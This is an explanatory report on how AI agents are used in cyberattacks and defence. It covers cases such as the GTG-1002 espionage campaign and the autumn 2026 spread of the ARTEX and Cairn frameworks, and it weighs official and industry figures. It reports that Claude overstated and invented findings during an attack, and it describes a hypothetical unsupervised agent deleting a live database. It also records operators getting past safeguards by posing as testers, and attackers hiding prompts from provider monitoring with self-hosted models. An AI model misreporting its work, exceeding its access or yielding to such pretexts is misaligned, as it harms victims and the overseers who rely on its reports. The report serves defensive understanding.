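# AI Agents in Cyberattack and Cyberdefence: Malicious Use, Careless Use and the Pace of Each Side

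## What do AI agents change about attacking and defending computer systems?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that plans and carries out steps toward a goal with little human input. Criminals and states now use agents to break into computer systems, while companies and volunteer programmers use them to find and repair flaws in software. Some agents have also done unintended damage while working on harmless tasks. The subject became pressing in autumn 2026, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported, in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. An agentic offensive framework is software that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion: finding a way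 in, extending access to further systems, and taking or damaging data.

### Agents, chatbots and scanners

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The two work in a loop until the task ends or somebody stops it. The model writes out an action, such as a command to list the files on a server. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model uses that result to write the next action. According to NIST, agents can already work like this for hours.

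If you ask a chatbot why a server keeps crashing, it gives an explanation, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent with access to the same server can read the logs, change a setting, restart the machine and check whether the crashes stop. NIST confined its inquiry to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". That seems the right distinction, since a chatbot's wrong answer does little to a computer until somebody acts on it.

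Many people draw the line elsewhere. *Lost in Definition*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that companies apply the word "agentic" to everything from simple chat assistants to systems that start actions by themselves. It also cites a survey across 116 countries in which 35 percent of organisations had begun to use agentic AI. Without a shared definition, it is hard to know what kinds of system those organisations were using.

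An agent also differs from an automatic scanner, a program that goes through a long list of machines and tests each one for a fixed list of known flaws. Attackers and defenders have used scanners for decades. According to Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, existing tools exploit known flaws by following instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent can adapt to a system for which nobody wrote instructions. Full automation is older than language models. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace it back to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which programs found and exploited flaws without human help. But the agents of that time relied on predefined rules and coped badly with anything outside them.

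Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explain why adaptation matters to defenders with the example of worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Every copy of a worm follows the same steps, so one repair, or one shared description of what the worm looks like, can stop them all. Defenders lose that advantage against agents that choose each step afresh. This is partly a forecast. By November 2026, CISA had seen a more modest change in practice. The frameworks let attackers hit more organisations, by a greater variety of paths, but changed neither the attackers' techniques nor the flaws they targeted.

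The more immediate change is in cost. For years, as Zhuo and colleagues argue, the shortage of skilled people protected most of the world's computers. An attacker could spend months on one valuable target or fire a generic tool at thousands, but could not afford a tailored attack on everybody. The arithmetic is simple. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, brings in *V* when it does and costs *c*, it pays whenever

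*p* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a small firm's records are worth $2,000 to a thief. An expert whose time costs $10,000 per target won't attack that firm, even if success is certain. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred tries brings in an average of $20 per attempt, so attacking every such firm is profitable even though the agent usually fails.

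The inequality leaves out the work of turning stolen records into money and avoiding arrest, which AI may not make cheaper at the same rate. It also describes thieves rather than spies. Zhuo and colleagues say they are modelling an attacker who wants the largest total profit and doesn't care which victims it comes from. A state that wants the files of one particular ministry would pay a few months of salaries to get them, with or without AI.

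### The life of a vulnerability

Most of the argument about AI and security depends on what happens to individual flaws, so the example below follows an invented but ordinary flaw from beginning to end.

A programmer adds a feature to a widely used piece of server software and forgets to include a check on who is allowed to use it. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Nobody notices it for four years, until a security researcher finds it and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. They confirm the problem, write a patch (a software update that repairs a vulnerability), test it, and publish it on 1 June.

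A patch protects a system only once somebody installs it. A bank installs this one on 2 June. A hospital waits until 1 September because the software runs inside a medical device and the manufacturer has to approve any change. A small firm whose only technician left last year never installs it.

Meanwhile, someone may write an exploit, a working way of using the vulnerability. If this happens before a patch exists, the vulnerability is a zero-day, meaning that no repair is available when someone finds or uses it. If it happens afterwards, the published patch will have helped attackers by showing where the flaw was. The important measure for each owner is the exposure window, the time between the first working exploit and the installation of the patch on that owner's system. The window is zero if the owner installs the patch before a working exploit exists.

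| First working exploit | Bank (installs 2 June) | Hospital (installs 1 September) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April, two months before the patch | 62 days | 153 days |
| 1 June, the day of the patch | 1 day | 92 days |
| 4 June, three days after the patch | 0 days | 89 days |

The bottom two rows show the effect of faster exploits. If AI lets attackers write the exploit on the day of the patch instead of three days later, the hospital's position hardly changes, because it was exposed for three months anyway. The bank, which installed the patch promptly, is now exposed for a day. Faster exploits therefore make careful organisations less safe first. Slow organisations gain most from installing patches faster, whatever attackers do.

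Organisations that are slow to install fixes still face more attacks, because attackers can make more attempts when each one takes less effort. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed fixes, and NCSC analysts described those owners as already in a race. People can also use the same tools to find more flaws that need fixing. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which many long-hidden flaws come to light in quick succession, followed by a rush of updates to install.

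*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Vulnerabilities arrive over time, wait to be discovered, compete for a limited capacity to patch, and leave once patched. For example, a software company that can repair 50 flaws a week can keep up with 40 reports a week. If AI doubles the reports to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a week and passes 1,500 within a year, even though the company works as fast as before. The paper also models attackers as a branching process, a population in which each member leaves a random number of successors, so the group of attackers targeting an open flaw can die out or multiply.

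In that model, discovering flaws and patching them are separate bottlenecks. In one scenario, patching improves enough that discovery becomes the weak point, and attacker growth overtakes it. A defender who spends heavily on one and nothing on the other may end up no safer. This result comes from a model, not a record of real attacks, but the logic seems hard to dispute, because attackers can exploit a flaw until its owner has both found and repaired it.

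### One skill for both sides

The attacker and the defender in this story do the same work until they find the flaw. Both read the code, look for a missing check and test whether it is really missing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, writes in *The AI Security Landscape* that agents that find zero-days in critical software benefit society when responsible defenders control them and pose significant risks when malicious actors do.

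Attack and defence overlap in writing exploits as well as in discovering flaws. Defenders routinely write exploits to convince maintainers that a reported flaw is real and to check whether a repair works. Security firms also carry out penetration tests, which are attacks made with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build agents that are good at attacking and confine them to audited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence. Whether or not such confinement would hold, removing all attack skill from a model would also make it much less useful to defenders.

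Once a flaw is discovered, attackers and defenders face uneven work. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to secure every entry point. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation from the US science academies, adds a second imbalance, in time. AI can help attackers do reconnaissance, search for flaws and write deceptive messages in fewer steps. It does less to speed up defenders' work of checking alerts and installing patches without breaking anything, because several teams have to agree.

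The rule that an attacker needs only one flaw slightly overstates the attacker's position. An intruder who gets in still has to extend their access, and each step gives defenders another chance to notice. Defenders also have a full view of their own systems, which outsiders lack, and the National Academies think AI could in time turn this into a lasting advantage.

### Malicious, careless and defensive deployments

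Since the skill is the same, the useful distinctions are about who runs an agent, for what purpose and with what precautions.

A malicious deployment is an agent run by someone who intends to break into, steal from or damage systems without permission. For example, a gang might set an agent on the websites of 5,000 dental practices, copy patient records wherever the agent gets in, and demand money for them. The gang might well choose an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run it without the developer's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that nobody can recall such a model after its release. Attribution (establishing who was behind the intrusion) may never succeed.

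A deployment is careless when someone runs an agent for a legitimate purpose without reasonable precautions, and the agent causes harm or exposes systems to it. Suppose an accountancy firm gives an agent the administrator's password, tells it to clear out old invoices and leaves it unsupervised over the weekend. The agent could delete the live customer database without any intruder being involved or anyone tampering with the model. NIST lists this among the security risks of agents, because an uncompromised model can still threaten data, for instance by following its instructions literally in a way that its user never wanted. The standard for reasonable precautions is still settling, but guidance from CISA and partner agencies gives a fair first idea. It advises against broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and calls for strong oversight and continuous monitoring.

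In a defensive deployment, the agent works to protect systems with their owner's permission. For example, a hospital's security team might have an agent search the hospital's own software for flaws every night and draft repairs. An engineer would read the drafts in the morning before anything changes.

These labels describe deployments, not pieces of software. According to the British agency, the frameworks behind the autumn attacks were originally designed for "red teaming", the practice of attacking one's own side as a test. A deployment's label can also change during use, as when a penetration test that began as defence becomes careless because its agent strays onto a stranger's network. One incident can involve both a malicious party and a careless one, for example if an outsider hides instructions in an invoice and the accountants' agent follows them.

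### Balance and pace

The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to carry out a successful attack compared with preventing one, at given levels of effort on each side. One way to measure it is to hold the defender's spending fixed and ask how much an attacker must spend for an even chance of getting in. If that amount falls, the balance has moved toward offence. Changes in effort can affect outcomes without moving the balance. Break-ins may double only because there are twice as many attackers, and a defender may get through a bad year unharmed only because it spent more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term.

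Arguments about the balance are often really arguments about pace, and people use that word for three different things.

Researchers test models' cyber abilities on cyber ranges, or measure their time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours a human expert would need) that a model completes at a stated success rate. These figures are rising fast, but they come from controlled settings. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the institute stressed how small and weakly defended the networks were.

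Another is how widely people use the ability, which can rise sharply while test scores stay the same. In the autumn attacks, skill that had existed for some time had become easy to get. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses exploited was new, and that the NCSC put the attackers' lower costs down largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models.

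Another factor is how fast organisations respond, meaning how soon they install a patch and how soon they achieve containment, which is cutting an intruder off by isolating machines or disabling accounts. Better models speed this up less than one would hope. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". The hospital in the example had its patch on 1 June but waited the next three months for a manufacturer's signature.

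## How did criminals and states first use AI agents in attacks?

In early 2025, attackers used language models as assistants. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, groups backed by China, Russia, North Korea and Iran asked Google's Gemini model to fix code, research security flaws and help them build tools. This made them faster but mostly gave them no new abilities. A person still read each answer and carried out the attack. Over the next year and a half, people began directing agents from one stage of an attack to the next and later, in some operations, picking targets and approving what the agent proposed.

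### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an early case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* on 27 August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious bodies. The criminal copied personal data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting the victims' files and selling the key as ransomware gangs usually do. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

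A criminal used Claude Code to find ways into networks, steal passwords and break in automatically. The criminal also let the agent make choices that a gang leader would normally make, such as which data to take and how to word the threats. The agent used the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand.

In a later account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic wrote that people had still been "very much in the loop" in this case. The agent helped make important decisions while a person directed the work. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a tool to screen automatically for similar activity and gave the authorities technical details.

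The August report also covered a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged that this seller could not have written or repaired the main components without Claude.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation in which people did much less of the work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group tried to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

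The group had built an agentic offensive framework (see section 1). Its software split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as legitimate security testers. Most of the tools Claude ran were ordinary open-source penetration-testing programs, and the group wrote code mainly to connect them to the model.

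Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. The table shows how they divided the work, with times from two examples that Anthropic gives.

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Surveying the target's systems | Nearly everything | Gave the initial direction |
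| Finding a flaw and getting in | 1–4 hours of work | 2–10 minutes, to review the findings and approve the break-in |
| Using stolen passwords | Tested them and mapped what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Searching and taking data | 2–6 hours of work | 5–20 minutes, to review the results and approve what to take |
| Keeping records | Everything | None |

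In the break-in example, the human share of the time is between 1 percent (two minutes to the agent's four hours) and 14 percent (ten minutes to the agent's one hour). But a small share of the work can include the main decisions. The people behind GTG-1002 decided whom to attack, whether to break in and what to steal. The extortionist delegated that last choice to the agent.

Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This makes the 80 to 90 percent figure harder to interpret, because Anthropic could not have seen or counted any checks the operators did outside Claude.

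### How autonomous was it?

Anthropic published its account on 13 November 2025. Outside critics doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed and objected that the company had released no technical evidence.

Doubts about the model's autonomy have some basis. Anthropic argued that the attack's pace, which peaked at several operations per second, proved that the model was acting autonomously. That pace rules out a person typing each request, but it doesn't show how much judgement the model exercised, because an ordinary script can send requests just as quickly.

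Better evidence came in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). They wrote that Claude had adapted when it met systems the operators had not anticipated, which a fixed script could not do. They also wrote that a person had directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine. But in one of its November examples, Anthropic had listed downloading the results among Claude's actions. The two accounts may concern different victims, but people have a somewhat larger role in the later one.

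The complaint about evidence was fair. Security companies normally publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. Other organisations can use these traces, such as network addresses, to check whether the same intruder has accessed their systems. The November report contained none, although Anthropic shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and victims. The report also didn't explain why Anthropic blamed the Chinese state. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's report of September 2026, described the campaign more cautiously as "suspected state-sponsored".

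Later events made the general claim much easier to believe, though Anthropic is still the only source for the exact percentage. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Google found similar operations in its own investigations.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported Google's statement that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. One group with alleged links to China had tried to build such a system with Gemini's help, but had not succeeded when Google disabled its accounts and other assets. This changed within weeks, as ARTEX and similar tools spread. On 17 November, Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported Google's statement that an AI framework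 had weaponized flaws autonomously in real attacks.

### From AI-written exploits to a six-hour campaign

In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of criminals holding a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). The criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks this may have stopped them.

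The flaw let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login. A programmer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. Traditional testing tools look for crashes and mishandled input, so they miss flaws like this one. A language model can infer from the code what the programmer meant to enforce and detect the contradiction.

Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred from the code that this exploit was written with AI, without having observed anyone use a model to write it. The code had a textbook-like layout, long explanatory notes and an invented severity rating. The group expressed high confidence in its conclusion and said it did not believe the model was Gemini. The inference seems sound, but it reveals little about how much the criminals contributed, and this method will work less well once attackers learn to remove such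 signs from their code.

The May report also described states automating their research. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group went further and ran agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of its agents kept a running record of the target's systems and used it to decide which tool to run next.

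A case in Google's September report shows how quickly an attacker could work with AI agents. During the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of written instructions to create a team of agents. The agents scanned other organisations for credentials (passwords and digital keys) and collected thousands of them. The attacker planned, built and ran the whole campaign in under six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

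The agents fixed their own technical problems, according to SiliconANGLE, and their traffic came from the first victim's network, so it looked legitimate. A person had still obtained the initial access, chosen the goal and written the instructions. The six hours do not include the earlier break-in that gave the attacker a base.

Press accounts differ on who was responsible. SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, a criminal group known for tampering with open-source software. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) refers only to a financially motivated actor, and SiliconANGLE does not name who carried out this attack either. It seems safer to treat the attacker as unidentified.

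Drawing on the case, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that criminals will favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". A security team that reviews its alerts every morning could have missed this entire campaign.

### What people kept for themselves

On 10 September 2026, two days after Google's report, Anthropic published its own collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The cases show how much a few people could now attempt.

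In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their target list. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform alone, including some people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine on the dark web where anybody could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. Anthropic says that one person built the entire search platform.

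Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it, worked on a larger scale. In one attack, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours during that operation, and Anthropic says that agents did nearly all the work.

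The state-linked attackers supervised their agents more closely, at least at the point of attack. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it when that happened, but a person chose each target.

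Anthropic found across its cases that people usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money, even where agents worked for hours or days without supervision. Mistakes in these tasks hurt the criminal most, so it makes sense that criminals would hand them to agents last.

Several of the most serious break-ins in the September report came from operations in which a person directed every step, so an attack's autonomy is a poor guide to its severity. More autonomy lets an attacker go after more victims, faster and for less money, but the damage to each victim depends on what the attacker gains access to. In section 1's inequality, agents lowered *c*, the cost of each attempt, and left *V*, the value of a success, roughly unchanged.

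### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case reports can't show what is common, because companies choose remarkable cases to report. Anthropic says its September cases are not typical. Guru, Moix and Klein's study is closer to a census. They began with accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and kept the 832 for which they had enough detail.

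They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- up to 35 points for the attacker, including clear intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection;
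- up to 35 points for how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for agents and programming interfaces than for ordinary chat;
- up to 30 points for the actual or potential impact.

Most of these people were still using the model to prepare attacks rather than carry them out. Guru and colleagues found that 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, the highest for any technique, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

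Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. To avoid comparing skill with itself, the researchers removed it from the risk score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remainder. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques used was no better a guide. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

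Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Orchestration here means the ability to build software around a model so that it carries out one stage of an attack after another. This conclusion fits the cases above, but the statistics support it only indirectly. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers never measured it across the 832 accounts. They rely heavily on a single example, GTG-1002, and on lateral movement as a proxy. According to the study, lateral movement is also among the most heavily weighted activities in the scoring, so some of the link between lateral movement and the score follows from how the researchers built the score.

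People who used only the chat interface had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used agents. If orchestration mattered most across the whole group, agent users would probably have scored higher, especially since the scoring gives them extra points.

The finding about skill also needs caution, because research by Talos, Cisco's security research group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*). Talos collected logs of prompts that attackers had left on their own computers while using several companies' AI tools. Beginners could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but they lacked the knowledge to improve them. Experts used the same tools to build far more capable programs.

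The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's score measures potential harm, so a beginner who asks for something dangerous can score highly even if the attack would have failed. Talos looked at what people managed to build, which is closer to what a defender needs to know. Even Anthropic's September cases include few obvious beginners. In one case, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had already interned at a security company.

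### What AI companies can't see

The most quoted result of the 832-account study is that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise, but it could explain all of it.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 900 malicious accounts are active in each half-year, 300 of them risky. In the first half, the company catches 10 percent of the risky accounts and 10 percent of the rest. That gives 30 risky accounts and 60 others, so 33 percent of the accounts it catches are risky. In the second half, it gets better at detecting dangerous behaviour and catches 25 percent of the risky accounts, but still 10 percent of the rest. It now catches 75 risky accounts and 60 others, and the risky share rises to 56 percent even though attackers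 have changed nothing. The real rise probably reflects both better detection and a change in attackers' behaviour, since separate evidence from Google and Talos also points to growing use, but we can't work out how much each contributed from the percentages alone.

A company also sees only how attackers use its own product. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its model had carried out most of an espionage campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covered the last three months of 2025, still mainly described attackers "achieving productivity gains". Both accounts may have been accurate, since different attackers may have preferred different models.

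Stolen access makes it harder for Anthropic to see who is misusing its models. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Such activity appears at first to come from the customer who owns the key. Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, but that may be because its safeguards worked or because it missed the activity.

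The companies have an interest in how these stories are told. A report that Claude did the work of a team of hackers is a warning, but it also advertises what Claude can do, and Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by recommending that defenders use AI. After the September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint was less true than it had been a year earlier, because Anthropic now included indicators of compromise for several cases. Other defenders can use these to look for the same attackers, but not to check how much of the work the model did.

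Evidence from outside the AI companies' own platforms helps, but it also has gaps. CyberInsider notes that Google's September report drew partly on investigations by Mandiant, the company's incident-response business. Mandiant's investigators can examine a break-in whichever model the attacker used, but only if the victim notices it and calls them. Talos learned from logs that careless attackers left where researchers could find them.

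Attackers who run a model themselves are the hardest to observe. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group with alleged links to China, installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. SiliconANGLE explains that this hid the group's prompts from the monitoring that commercial AI services do. Running the models this way also required no account that an AI company could ban.

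## What happened when AI attack tools spread in autumn 2026?

The GTG-1002 group had to write its own software to direct its agents. By autumn 2026, an attacker could download similar software for free. The best-known example was ARTEX, an open penetration-testing framework that appeared in July, according to Marchive's *Test d'intrusion* (2026). CISA also lists Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI as agentic offensive frameworks.

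### From testing tool to attackers' tool

Attackers took up ARTEX within weeks. myITforum's *ARTEX Explained* puts the first malicious use in August, while *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (Marchive, 2026) says the wave began in Asia in September. A few early attacks may have come before the wave. South Korean financial institutions were among the first known victims. According to myITforum, the breaches exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people, but the figure comes from one unsigned article. Attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges, as Greig (2026) reported in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. Cairn spread in much the same way. In September, Gambit Security described a criminal group that had used it to break into online retailers.

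On 8 October, after the misuse had become public, ARTEX's author took the code down and announced that the project would become closed-source. This came too late to have much effect, because other programmers already had copies. A month later, researchers found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed on the internet, at least a tenth of them in use alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. This figure indicates how far the software had spread, but it is a poor count of attackers because it probably includes honest testers who were careless with their settings, and it leaves out attackers who hid their installations.

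Press reports of attacks with ARTEX appeared in October, and most of the major warnings followed in November. On 6 November, Microsoft wrote about criminals using ARTEX against the financial sector. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November, Google described several of the frameworks on 17 November, and CISA issued an alert on 30 November. The FBI's alert came about four months after ARTEX became public and five weeks after its author withdrew it.

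By then, very different attackers were using the same software. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) mentions both extortion gangs and state-sponsored groups. Microsoft said that prominent state-backed groups in China had adopted ARTEX. It also linked Chinese state-backed attackers to the use of ARTEX in a supply-chain attack on ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. A supply-chain attack reaches customers through their supplier. Google saw Cairn used in break-ins at US aerospace companies.

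It is less clear how much the frameworks helped beginners. The FBI wrote that ARTEX "enables threat actors with minimal technical expertise to conduct complex, multi-target operations", and Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) likewise describes such tools as lowering the skill an attacker needs. Earlier in the year, Talos had found that beginners using AI got little further than crude programs that they couldn't improve. A framework might change that, because an expert has already done the hard work of building software that carries an attack from one stage to the next. But the FBI and Talos were describing what the tools make possible, and there is little public evidence so far of novices breaking in with ARTEX. Most of the users that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have described publicly are state-linked groups or organised criminals.

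### What the official figures count

Governments began publishing figures in late November. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) gives the figures for the United States and Canada, and The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) gives those for Switzerland and Italy. The private-sector figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Claims Journal carried the survey in full in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

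| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | "Numerous" incidents by November | Incidents involving the frameworks at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure |
| Switzerland's cybersecurity agency | 5 attacks, 4 of them successful | Confirmed attacks with AI agents, all reported within a few days |
| Canadian cyber officials | Under 3 hours | Time from choosing a target to privileged access to cloud systems, in some incidents |
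| Italy's incident response team | A large number of systems within a few hours | Break-ins by agents in campaigns that the team observed itself |
| Many of the 16 firms | 30–100% more breaches in October | Breaches of every kind, with or without AI |

These figures can't be added together, because they measure different things. The American one isn't really a number, since a CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that CISA's alert also named no culprits and included no indicators of compromise.

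Switzerland's count, four successes in five attacks, is the most exact and also the easiest to misread. It probably overstates how often attacks succeed, because some victims, including small and medium-sized companies, came forward voluntarily, and a company is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. On 24 November the Swiss agency wrote that agents had got into the victims' systems in every case it knew of. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, gave the figure as four out of five. The agency hasn't explained the change, though a report of a failed attack may have arrived in between. Three of the five attacks were on operators of critical infrastructure, such as power or water suppliers. Two of those succeeded, without major disruption, and it isn't known who was responsible.

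The same agency reported that the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October. This figure does not measure the number of attacks.

Canada's three hours describes some incidents, not the average one. It also isn't obviously faster than what skilled criminals had managed before. The ShinyHunters-linked group, working with Claude, had gone from a stolen access token to control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The starting points differ, since the Canadian clock starts when the attacker picks a target and the ShinyHunters clock starts with a token already in hand. Still, the comparison suggests that the frameworks mainly spread a pace that the best attackers had already reached. (myITforum credits the three-hour figure to the FBI, but Greig attributes it to Canadian officials, so it is probably one finding and not two.)

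### Which breaches involved agents?

Dozens of government departments and companies disclosed breaches in the same weeks. Greig lists the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the federal courts and the FBI. He doesn't report that agents carried out any of these breaches. Some of them may also be among CISA's incidents, since those include attacks on civilian federal agencies, but CISA hasn't identified its cases.

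The evidence is better for a smaller group of cases. The Swiss and Italian agencies identified AI agents in the cases they described, and Amazon found the records of a Cairn campaign against universities. Perplexity, an AI search company, published its own account of an attack that used Cairn.

Some official statements leave the role of AI unclear. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI, and Canada's government said that AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure, according to *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026). An attack that "used AI" may have involved agents from start to finish, or only a person asking a chatbot to fix a script.

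People in the security industry call the period "Black October", a label that covers different kinds of events. Claims Journal mentions the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October in connection with breaches "attributed to AI tools", but doesn't identify who attributed them. The article also mentions that European governments took websites offline on 21 October, after researchers had used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. That discovery wasn't a break-in, and it looks more like the start of the "patch wave" that Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC had warned about.

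### Fully booked

The response firms' figures are the best available measure of the total load on defenders, but the firms used different baselines. Kroll, LevelBlue and Booz Allen Hamilton compared October 2026 with October 2025 and found rises of 72, 60 and 27 percent respectively. Cisco compared October with its own average for 2026 and found that incidents had more than doubled. Kobie summarises the survey by saying that breaches have doubled in a year, which treats the highest result as the overall one.

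The largest increases were often in requests for help. GuidePoint Security received five times as many calls for response teams from its regular customers, and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, received three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. Requests can grow faster than attacks, because alarming news makes people call about things they would have ignored in August, and because one victim may ask several firms before finding one that accepts the job. These effects don't explain the whole increase, since Sygnia, an Israeli response firm, reported that attacks themselves had tripled from a year earlier.

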